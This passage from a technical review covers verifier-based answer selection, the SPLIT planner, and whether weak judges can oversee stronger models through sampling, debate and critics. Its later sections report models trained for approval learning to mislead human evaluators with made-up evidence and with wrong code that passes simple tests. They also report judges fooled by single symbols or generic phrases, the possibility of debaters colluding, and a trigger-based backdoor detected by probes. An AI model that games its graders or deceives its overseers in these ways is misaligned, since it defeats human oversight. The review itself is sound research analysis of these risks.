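On AIME 2025, the reasoning verifier overtook these combined methods only at budgets slightly larger than the cost of generating 32 solutions.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

A plan specifies the generators, the number of samples, and the number of judge calls or the acceptance threshold. The best plan depends on the budget, the models and the verifier, so Iyengar developed SPLIT, a planner that chooses one using pilot data. The user draws a small pilot, typically 8 to 64 samples per task on a set of tasks with known answers, and runs the verifier on the samples. From the results, SPLIT estimates how solve rates vary between tasks, how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers, how much different generators' failures overlap, and how much repeated judge calls agree. It then uses these estimates in the success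 formula derived earlier to predict the accuracy of every plan within the budget, and picks the plan with the highest prediction.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same MATH problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their solve rates. If their failures were independent, mixing the two would add about 5 points. SPLIT, which allows for shared failures, predicted a gain of 2.4 points, closer to the actual gain of 1.6.

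Iyengar fitted SPLIT on half of each benchmark's tasks and tested its plans on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each approach fell below the best plan in hindsight, averaged over budgets.

| Setting | SPLIT | Rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues | Another fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.5 | 12.0 | 12.4 (strongest model only) |
| CodeContests, simulated verifier | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 (strongest model only) |
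| CodeContests, public tests | 0.6 | not tested | 0.9 (strongest model only) |
| MATH-500, model judges | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.7 (nine judge calls per answer) |
| GPQA, model judges | 0.02 | 1.2 | 3.8 (nine judge calls per answer) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.3 | not tested | 2.6 (threshold always 0.5) |

SPLIT was 0.02 to 0.8 points below the best plan across all settings, while every fixed rule that Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. For example, using one judge call per answer was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlap less and extra calls help.

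The 12-point losses on MATH are weaker evidence against the two rules than their size suggests, because they come mainly from budgets too small for even one answer from the 70-billion-parameter model. Both rules require that model, so they submit nothing at those budgets, while SPLIT draws three answers from the 8-billion-parameter model and gets 36% right. A sensible user would switch to the smaller model without a planner. Singhi and colleagues had studied only how to divide a budget with one generator, and Iyengar notes that the result doesn't count against their original claim.

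SPLIT only has to rank the plans correctly. If it overestimates every plan's accuracy by ten points, it still picks the best one. On MATH, its largest error in predicting accuracy averaged 11 points, yet the plans it chose were only half a point below the best.

The user has to choose a suitable version of SPLIT. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that assumed the same true positive rate for every issue fell 2.4 points short, hardly better than the fixed threshold. The judge is more lenient on easy issues, and the version in the table allows for this. Choosing between the two versions automatically fell 0.6 points short.

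The pilot also has to use tasks and models similar to those the user will deploy. Iyengar used the oldest coding agents in a collection to forecast the coverage of the whole collection, and when the pilot was small, every method badly underestimated it. A new generator needs a new pilot because the verifier's error rates change with the generator.

### Thresholds, early stopping and abstention

How strict a verifier should be depends on how many attempts the system gets. In the SWE-bench case described earlier, with one attempt per issue, a threshold of 0.5 discarded about 23% of the correct patches and lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. SPLIT used no threshold for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

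The success formula shows why. Take a task with a solve rate of 32.5%. Suppose a lenient threshold accepts 77% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones, and a strict one accepts 50% and 10%. (The 77% matches the measured drop, and the other rates are made up.)

| Attempts | No threshold | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 25% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 39% | 29% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% | 46% |
| 8 | 33% | 55% | 62% |
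| No limit | 33% | 55% | 71% |

With few attempts, a strict threshold often leaves nothing to submit. With many attempts, at least one patch nearly always passes, and a strict threshold makes that patch more likely to be correct.

These figures count an abstention as a failure, as Iyengar does. If wrong answers do no harm, the system might as well submit its best rejected patch instead of abstaining. Never abstaining is one advantage of always submitting the highest-scoring patch, which beat the best fixed threshold by 4.4 points with 16 attempts.

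If a wrong answer does cost something, a threshold can pay even with one attempt. Let a correct answer earn 1 point and a wrong one lose k points. Filtering a single answer improves the expected score when

k > (1 − t)p / ((1 − f)(1 − p)).

The numerator is the share of attempts that are correct but rejected, and the denominator is the share that are wrong and rejected. With the lenient threshold in the table, filtering is worthwhile if k is above about 0.16. So although this threshold lowers the number of resolved issues, it would be worth using if the harm from a bad patch were even a fifth of the benefit from a good one.

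A system with a pass/fail verifier can also stop as soon as one answer passes, since a later passing answer on the same task would be no more likely to be right. On CodeContests, stopping early gave about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less compute, with the largest reduction at the largest budget.

When Iyengar gave the saved compute to tasks that had no accepted program yet, success rose by an average of 0.56 percentage points over SPLIT's fixed plan. With the largest budget, it rose from 15.3% to 16.0%. The gain was small partly because none of the generators ever solved most of the tasks. The public tests rarely accepted wrong programs, but with a weaker verifier this policy would be riskier because it uses the saved compute on hard tasks, where accepted answers are more often wrong. If wrong answers are harmful, it may be better to leave that compute unused and submit nothing.

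### What no selection rule can add

Selection can't make an answer more likely to be right than its score indicates. Suppose a rule sees only the scores of independently drawn answers to one question. Any answer it returns has a chance of being right equal to the share of correct answers among all those with the same score. The rule's accuracy is an average of these shares, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

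In the earlier example, a judge gave high scores to 20 correct and 8 wrong answers out of every 1,000. If the order within this group is random, no threshold, weighting or number of samples can raise accuracy above 71%.

If the 8 wrong answers have the highest scores, however, a rule that skips them and picks from the next 20 approaches 100%. The user needs labels to discover this rule, and a random sample of 100 labelled answers would on average include less than one of the 8. InferenceTimePessimism and softened best-of-n can't skip these answers because they never give a higher-scoring answer less weight than a lower-scoring one.

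Huang and colleagues prove a related limit that also covers rules that use the generator's own probabilities. For any such rule, and any C of at least 16 that the generator allows, there is a reward model with error ε for which the rule falls short of the comparison system by at least ε√C/4. With a solve rate of 1% (C = 100) and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at least 2.5 percentage points. InferenceTimePessimism with the right β matches this limit up to a constant factor, so another way of using the same scores could improve on its worst case by at most that factor.

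Voting can exceed the limit on scores alone because it also uses how often solutions reach the same answer. In tests by Montgomery and colleagues, a weighted vote was 8 points more accurate than best-of-32 on AIME 2025, even though both used the same scores for the same solutions. Agreement helps only if the generator doesn't keep repeating the same mistake.

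## Whether many samples and a weak judge can oversee a stronger model

The methods in the last section need problems with known answers to set thresholds, weights and sample counts. In the AI safety proposal introduced in the first section, where a weak judge oversees a stronger model, such answers may be missing. The judge, a person or a model, can't do the task itself, so it asks the stronger model for many attempts, rejects those in which it finds a fault, and uses one of the rest.

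The precision limit applies here too. If the overseer accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, acceptance multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.

| Strong model's solve rate | Limit on accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 4% |

This mediocre judge removes nearly three quarters of the strong model's errors if the model is usually right, but if the model is rarely right, almost everything the judge accepts is wrong. Real judges can be worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on noisy verifiers in reinforcement learning, cites a model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500. If these figures are shares of the wrong and the correct answers, respectively, the multiplier is only 2.5.

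The table also treats the judge's error rates as fixed, but in oversight the wrong answers come from a model that knows the subject better than the judge and may be better at sounding right.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each verifier reasoned about an answer and then gave a verdict, without seeing the answer key. When stronger models wrote the answers, verifiers rejected substantially fewer of the wrong ones and accepted only slightly more of the correct ones. The same happens with fixed unit tests.

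Using a stronger verifier didn't always help. Models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers on problems of medium difficulty, but the relationship was weaker or irregular on easy and hard ones. When the generator was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o sometimes helped no more as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much.

Weak generators, whose errors are easier to catch, can gain more than strong ones from the same judge. When GPT-4o checked the answers, the accuracy gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B shrank by 75.7%.

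As in the earlier comparison of models on unit tests, a strong model's accepted answers can still be better than a weak model's, because fewer of its answers are wrong before judging. But the overseer's confidence in them then has to come mostly from the model's track record. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts all of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The limit on the accuracy of accepted answers is then 91%. If the model is right only half the time on some kind of task, the limit there is 71%, and the overseer may not know which tasks those are.

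If the verifier gives scores, the overseer can also reset the passing threshold for each generator. In Iyengar's test of 19 reward models, described earlier, the stronger generator's answers scored higher whether they were right or wrong. Resetting the threshold corrected for this, so its wrong answers no longer passed more often than the weaker generator's.

The reset requires answers from the new generator that are known to be correct, so that the user can find the score that 90% of them exceed. Iyengar had the answer key to MATH-500. An overseer who can't solve the task has no key, and finding correct answers takes the most labelling where the model seldom succeeds. At a solve rate of 1%, the overseer would have to label about 10,000 answers to find 100 correct ones. Even then, the reset only makes the judge about as accurate on the new generator as it was on the old one, which may not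 be accurate enough.

Setting the threshold on easier tasks with known answers avoids the labelling problem, but the threshold would probably be too strict for harder tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accept a larger share of correct answers on easy problems than on hard ones. A threshold that passes 90% of correct answers to easy questions would therefore probably pass a smaller share on the hard questions the overseer cares about.

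### One adviser or two debaters

Two 2024 experiments tested whether argument could help a weak judge. In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question the adviser.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used two-choice questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters and advisers could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could not read it. A tool marked the quotes that appeared in the text. Each adviser argued for the correct answer in half of the cases and the wrong one in the rest.

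| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge with one adviser was right 54% of the time, little better than guessing. Because the adviser was right half the time, the judge accepted correct advice only 8 percentage points more often than wrong advice. If it accepted 80% of the correct advice, for example, it accepted 72% of the wrong advice, and its approval multiplied the odds that the advice was correct by just 1.1. In debate, the judge chose the correct side 76% of the time, so its choice multiplied the odds by about 3.

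Khan and colleagues then used best-of-N to make the arguments more persuasive. The strong model wrote N versions of each argument for its assigned answer, and GPT-4-Turbo, which couldn't see the story either, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. With one adviser, judge accuracy fell as N increased, because selection helped advisers more when they argued for the wrong answer. In debate, accuracy rose, because selection helped the side with the correct answer more.

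Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest already argue well for correct answers and poorly for wrong ones, so selection has more room to improve the wrong arguments, including by finding deceptive approaches. In a debate, the opponent can answer a misleading argument with a quote from the story. Quotes mattered a great deal, and accuracy fell with both debaters and advisers when the researchers removed them.

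Taking the majority of several verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy by 4 points in debate, but lowered it by up to half a point with a single adviser. As with the panels described earlier, repetition helps only if the judge is more likely to be right than wrong.

The judge in this experiment was artificially weak, because it lacked only the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a broader test on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions for which the judge had the same information as the debater or adviser but was a weaker model. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated and advised, and four models of equal or lower ability judged.

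Debate again beat the single adviser, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, it hardly beat having no help. GPT-3.5 judged slightly more accurately after a debate than when it answered alone. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with the debate.

Best-of-N selection didn't reproduce the earlier gain either. Kenton and colleagues tested it only for debaters, generating four versions of each argument and having Gemini 1.5 Pro pick the most persuasive. Persuasiveness went up, but judge accuracy did not rise significantly. They call this a mildly negative sign for training models to debate, since best-of-N is a stand-in for training that takes less compute. Khan and colleagues used up to 32 versions and only one kind of task, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

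Another of their comparisons is closer to real oversight, because the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen. On the text questions without a hidden article, that answer was correct 84% of the time, and judges found it about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. The multiplier is then close to 1, so an overseer who keeps only the answers it finds convincing is still right about 84% of the time. When a second model had to argue against the chosen answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the correct ones.

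### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* drops the rule that the second model must disagree. A proposer writes a solution and defends it, then a critic agrees or disagrees and explains why. A weaker judge, which can see the whole task, decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is the same procedure without the critic. The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The last column shows the change in macro-F1, a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and wrong solutions.

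| Stronger model and judge | Task | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

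The size of the capability gap doesn't explain who benefited. The first two pairs have almost the same gap, but the critic helped one of them a lot and the other hardly at all. (With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain was 7.3.)

The pairs that gained differed from those that didn't in whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and in whether the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges in those pairs also did much less checking of their own once they had a critique, and summarised its objections as testimony. With only five pairs, this explanation is a hypothesis.

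In the three pairs that gained, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and its false positive rate falls from 30% to 21%. The multiplier then rises from 3.0 to 4.3, which raises the limit from 82% to 87% at a solve rate of 60%, but only from 3% to 4% at a solve rate of 1%. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

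The researchers recommend checking before deployment that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge verifies the critic's claims. The first check again requires tasks with known answers.

These judges assessed one answer at a time, but an overseer who draws many samples has to choose among them. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested model judges on the work of research agents and found them less accurate at picking a verified good run from a group with four to seven flawed ones than at scoring it against one flawed run. Some of the drop comes from having more flawed runs to outscore. If a good run outscores a typical flawed one 90% of the time, the chance that it outscores all of five flawed ones can be as low as 59%.

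### How wide a gap oversight can bridge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent. They give each side an Elo rating, the system that chess uses to predict who will win. If the overseer's rating in the game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

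An opponent rated 400 points higher wins about 91% of the time. The researchers then measured how a model's rating in each game depends on its general ability. As the measure of general ability, they used the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on model answers.

In the debate experiments, more capable judges did better on three of four sets of questions. More capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge, probably because they faced equally strong opponents. On the fourth set, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

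Overseers might also bridge a wide gap in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so splitting the gap helps only if the game favours overseers. If game ratings rise point for point with general ability, and overseer and opponent have even chances when they are equally able, a single step of 400 points has a 9% chance of success. Two steps of 200 points each have a 24% chance, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game instead gives overseers an 800-point advantage at equal ability, the single step succeeds 91% of the time and the two smaller steps both succeed 94% of the time, with no further gain from a third step.

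Engels and colleagues use the ratings measured for debate to estimate a 51.7% chance of success at a general gap of 400 points, and less for stronger systems. A judge guessing between two answers would be right half the time. The estimate also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, and the researchers note that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

### From selecting answers to training on them

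Developers also use verifiers in training, where they can fine-tune a model on accepted answers or reward acceptance through reinforcement learning. Dorner and colleagues prove that the two methods are closely related. Their theorem covers training with a reward of 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for each rejected one, minus β times the KL divergence from the original model.

The best policy under this objective starts from the original model's probabilities, multiplies those of accepted answers by e^(1/β), and rescales everything to add up to 1. If the verifier accepts every correct answer and a share f of wrong ones, accuracy on a question is then

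p·e^(1/β) / (s·e^(1/β) + 1 − s),

where s is again the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, accuracy is 22% at β = 1, 38% at β = 0.5 and 66% at β = 0.2. As β approaches zero it approaches 69%, the same limit as for rejection sampling.

Dorner and colleagues conclude only that the limit might carry over to trained models. The theorem describes the best possible policy on a single question with a fixed verifier. Real training updates one set of weights on many questions, so what a model learns on one question affects the others. The model could end up more accurate than the limit if wrong acceptances are scattered at random while correct answers share a sound method, or less accurate if one trick gets wrong answers accepted on many questions. With no penalty, any policy whose answers always pass earns full reward, even one that gives the same wrong answer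 every time.

Training can find such tricks because some judges are easy to fool. *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols or generic opening phrases raised average false positive rates to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Larger judges were not consistently harder to fool. At a false positive rate of 80.6%, a judge's acceptance can multiply the odds that an answer is correct by at most 1.24.

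### People after a model has trained for their approval

Human judges have the same problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward stands in for people's approval. In one task, the models answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for their answers. The reward came from a model trained either on judgments of such arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, the models wrote programs and were rewarded for passing the two simplest unit tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

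Forty-five evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten for each program. The false positive rates below come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
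| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. For programming, at a solve rate of 50%, the higher false positive rate lowers the limit from 77% to 68%, even if evaluators accept every correct program.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them slightly more, so lack of effort does not explain their mistakes. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while those from the original model typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also more complex and harder to read. In the reading task, the model learned to support wrong answers with more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent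 arguments.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the damage seems to come from the faulty reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

This is a more serious problem than a judge with a fixed false positive rate, because an overseer could measure the rate, train a model to get the judge's approval, and then rely on the old measurement after training has made it inaccurate.

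### When noisy verdicts do little harm

Stroebl and colleagues warn that training data selected by an imperfect verifier will include mislabelled examples. How much this matters varies a great deal. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on programs that a stronger model, usually DeepSeek-V3, had written and tested with its own unit tests.

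Experts judged only 21% of the generated test suites to be both correct and complete, and about half to be correct but missing cases. Of the programs that failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts.

Even so, stricter filtering often made the trained model less accurate. Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but requiring three or four lowered it. The extra tests removed many of the harder problems, which are more useful for training. Accepting programs that passed only 60% to 80% of their tests generally worked better than requiring them to pass every test.

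On a difficult benchmark, lowering the requirement to 70% improved results by about a point when the tests were written to target edge cases, but reduced them by half a point when the tests were basic.

In another comparison, the researchers trained models on two sets of solutions to the same 41,000 problems. Solutions in one set passed 85% of their tests on average, and those in the other passed 5%. The model trained on the better set scored 3 points higher. Correctness therefore helped, but surprisingly little, perhaps because a failing program can still contain useful techniques.

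These results are compatible with the harm that Wen and colleagues found. In the programming experiment, the stronger model wasn't rewarded for fooling the tests when it wrote its solutions, and the smaller model learned from a fixed set of those solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers and is rewarded whenever one passes, so wrong answers that exploit the verifier's weaknesses become more common in the training data. Gureja and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning.

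### What an overseer has to be able to measure

Selection can work very well with judges no larger than the generator. In tests from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, the best single reward model raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 78.0% to 94.4% on MATH-500 and from 42.9% to 58.4% on GPQA Diamond. An ensemble of the five most accurate reward models reached 95.4% and 64.1%.

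But identifying the most accurate reward models requires labelled answers. A plain average of ten leading reward models did slightly worse on both benchmarks than taking the first answer.

A few samples give most of the benefit when the strong model is often right. With the judge from the start of this section and a solve rate of 50%, one sample yields an accepted correct answer 40% of the time, two samples 60% and four samples 75%. The limit is 80%, so an overseer gains little by drawing hundreds of samples instead of four.

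Drawing hundreds of samples is useful when correct answers are rare, but the overseer then needs evidence that false positives are extremely rare too. If a judge rejects all of n wrong answers in a test, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 wrong answers, and below 0.1% about 3,000. Someone has to know that these answers are wrong, and the answers should come from the same generator and kind of task that the judge will be used on.

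Without labels, researchers can still test a judge by planting errors in correct answers and measuring how often it accepts the altered answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but also rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Planted errors may be easier to catch than those a strong model makes on its own.

Wen and colleagues found a large difference of this kind with another detection method, which reads a model's internal activations. It identified flawed programs almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993, when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write them in response to a trigger. It did little better than chance on wrong programs from the model trained for human approval.
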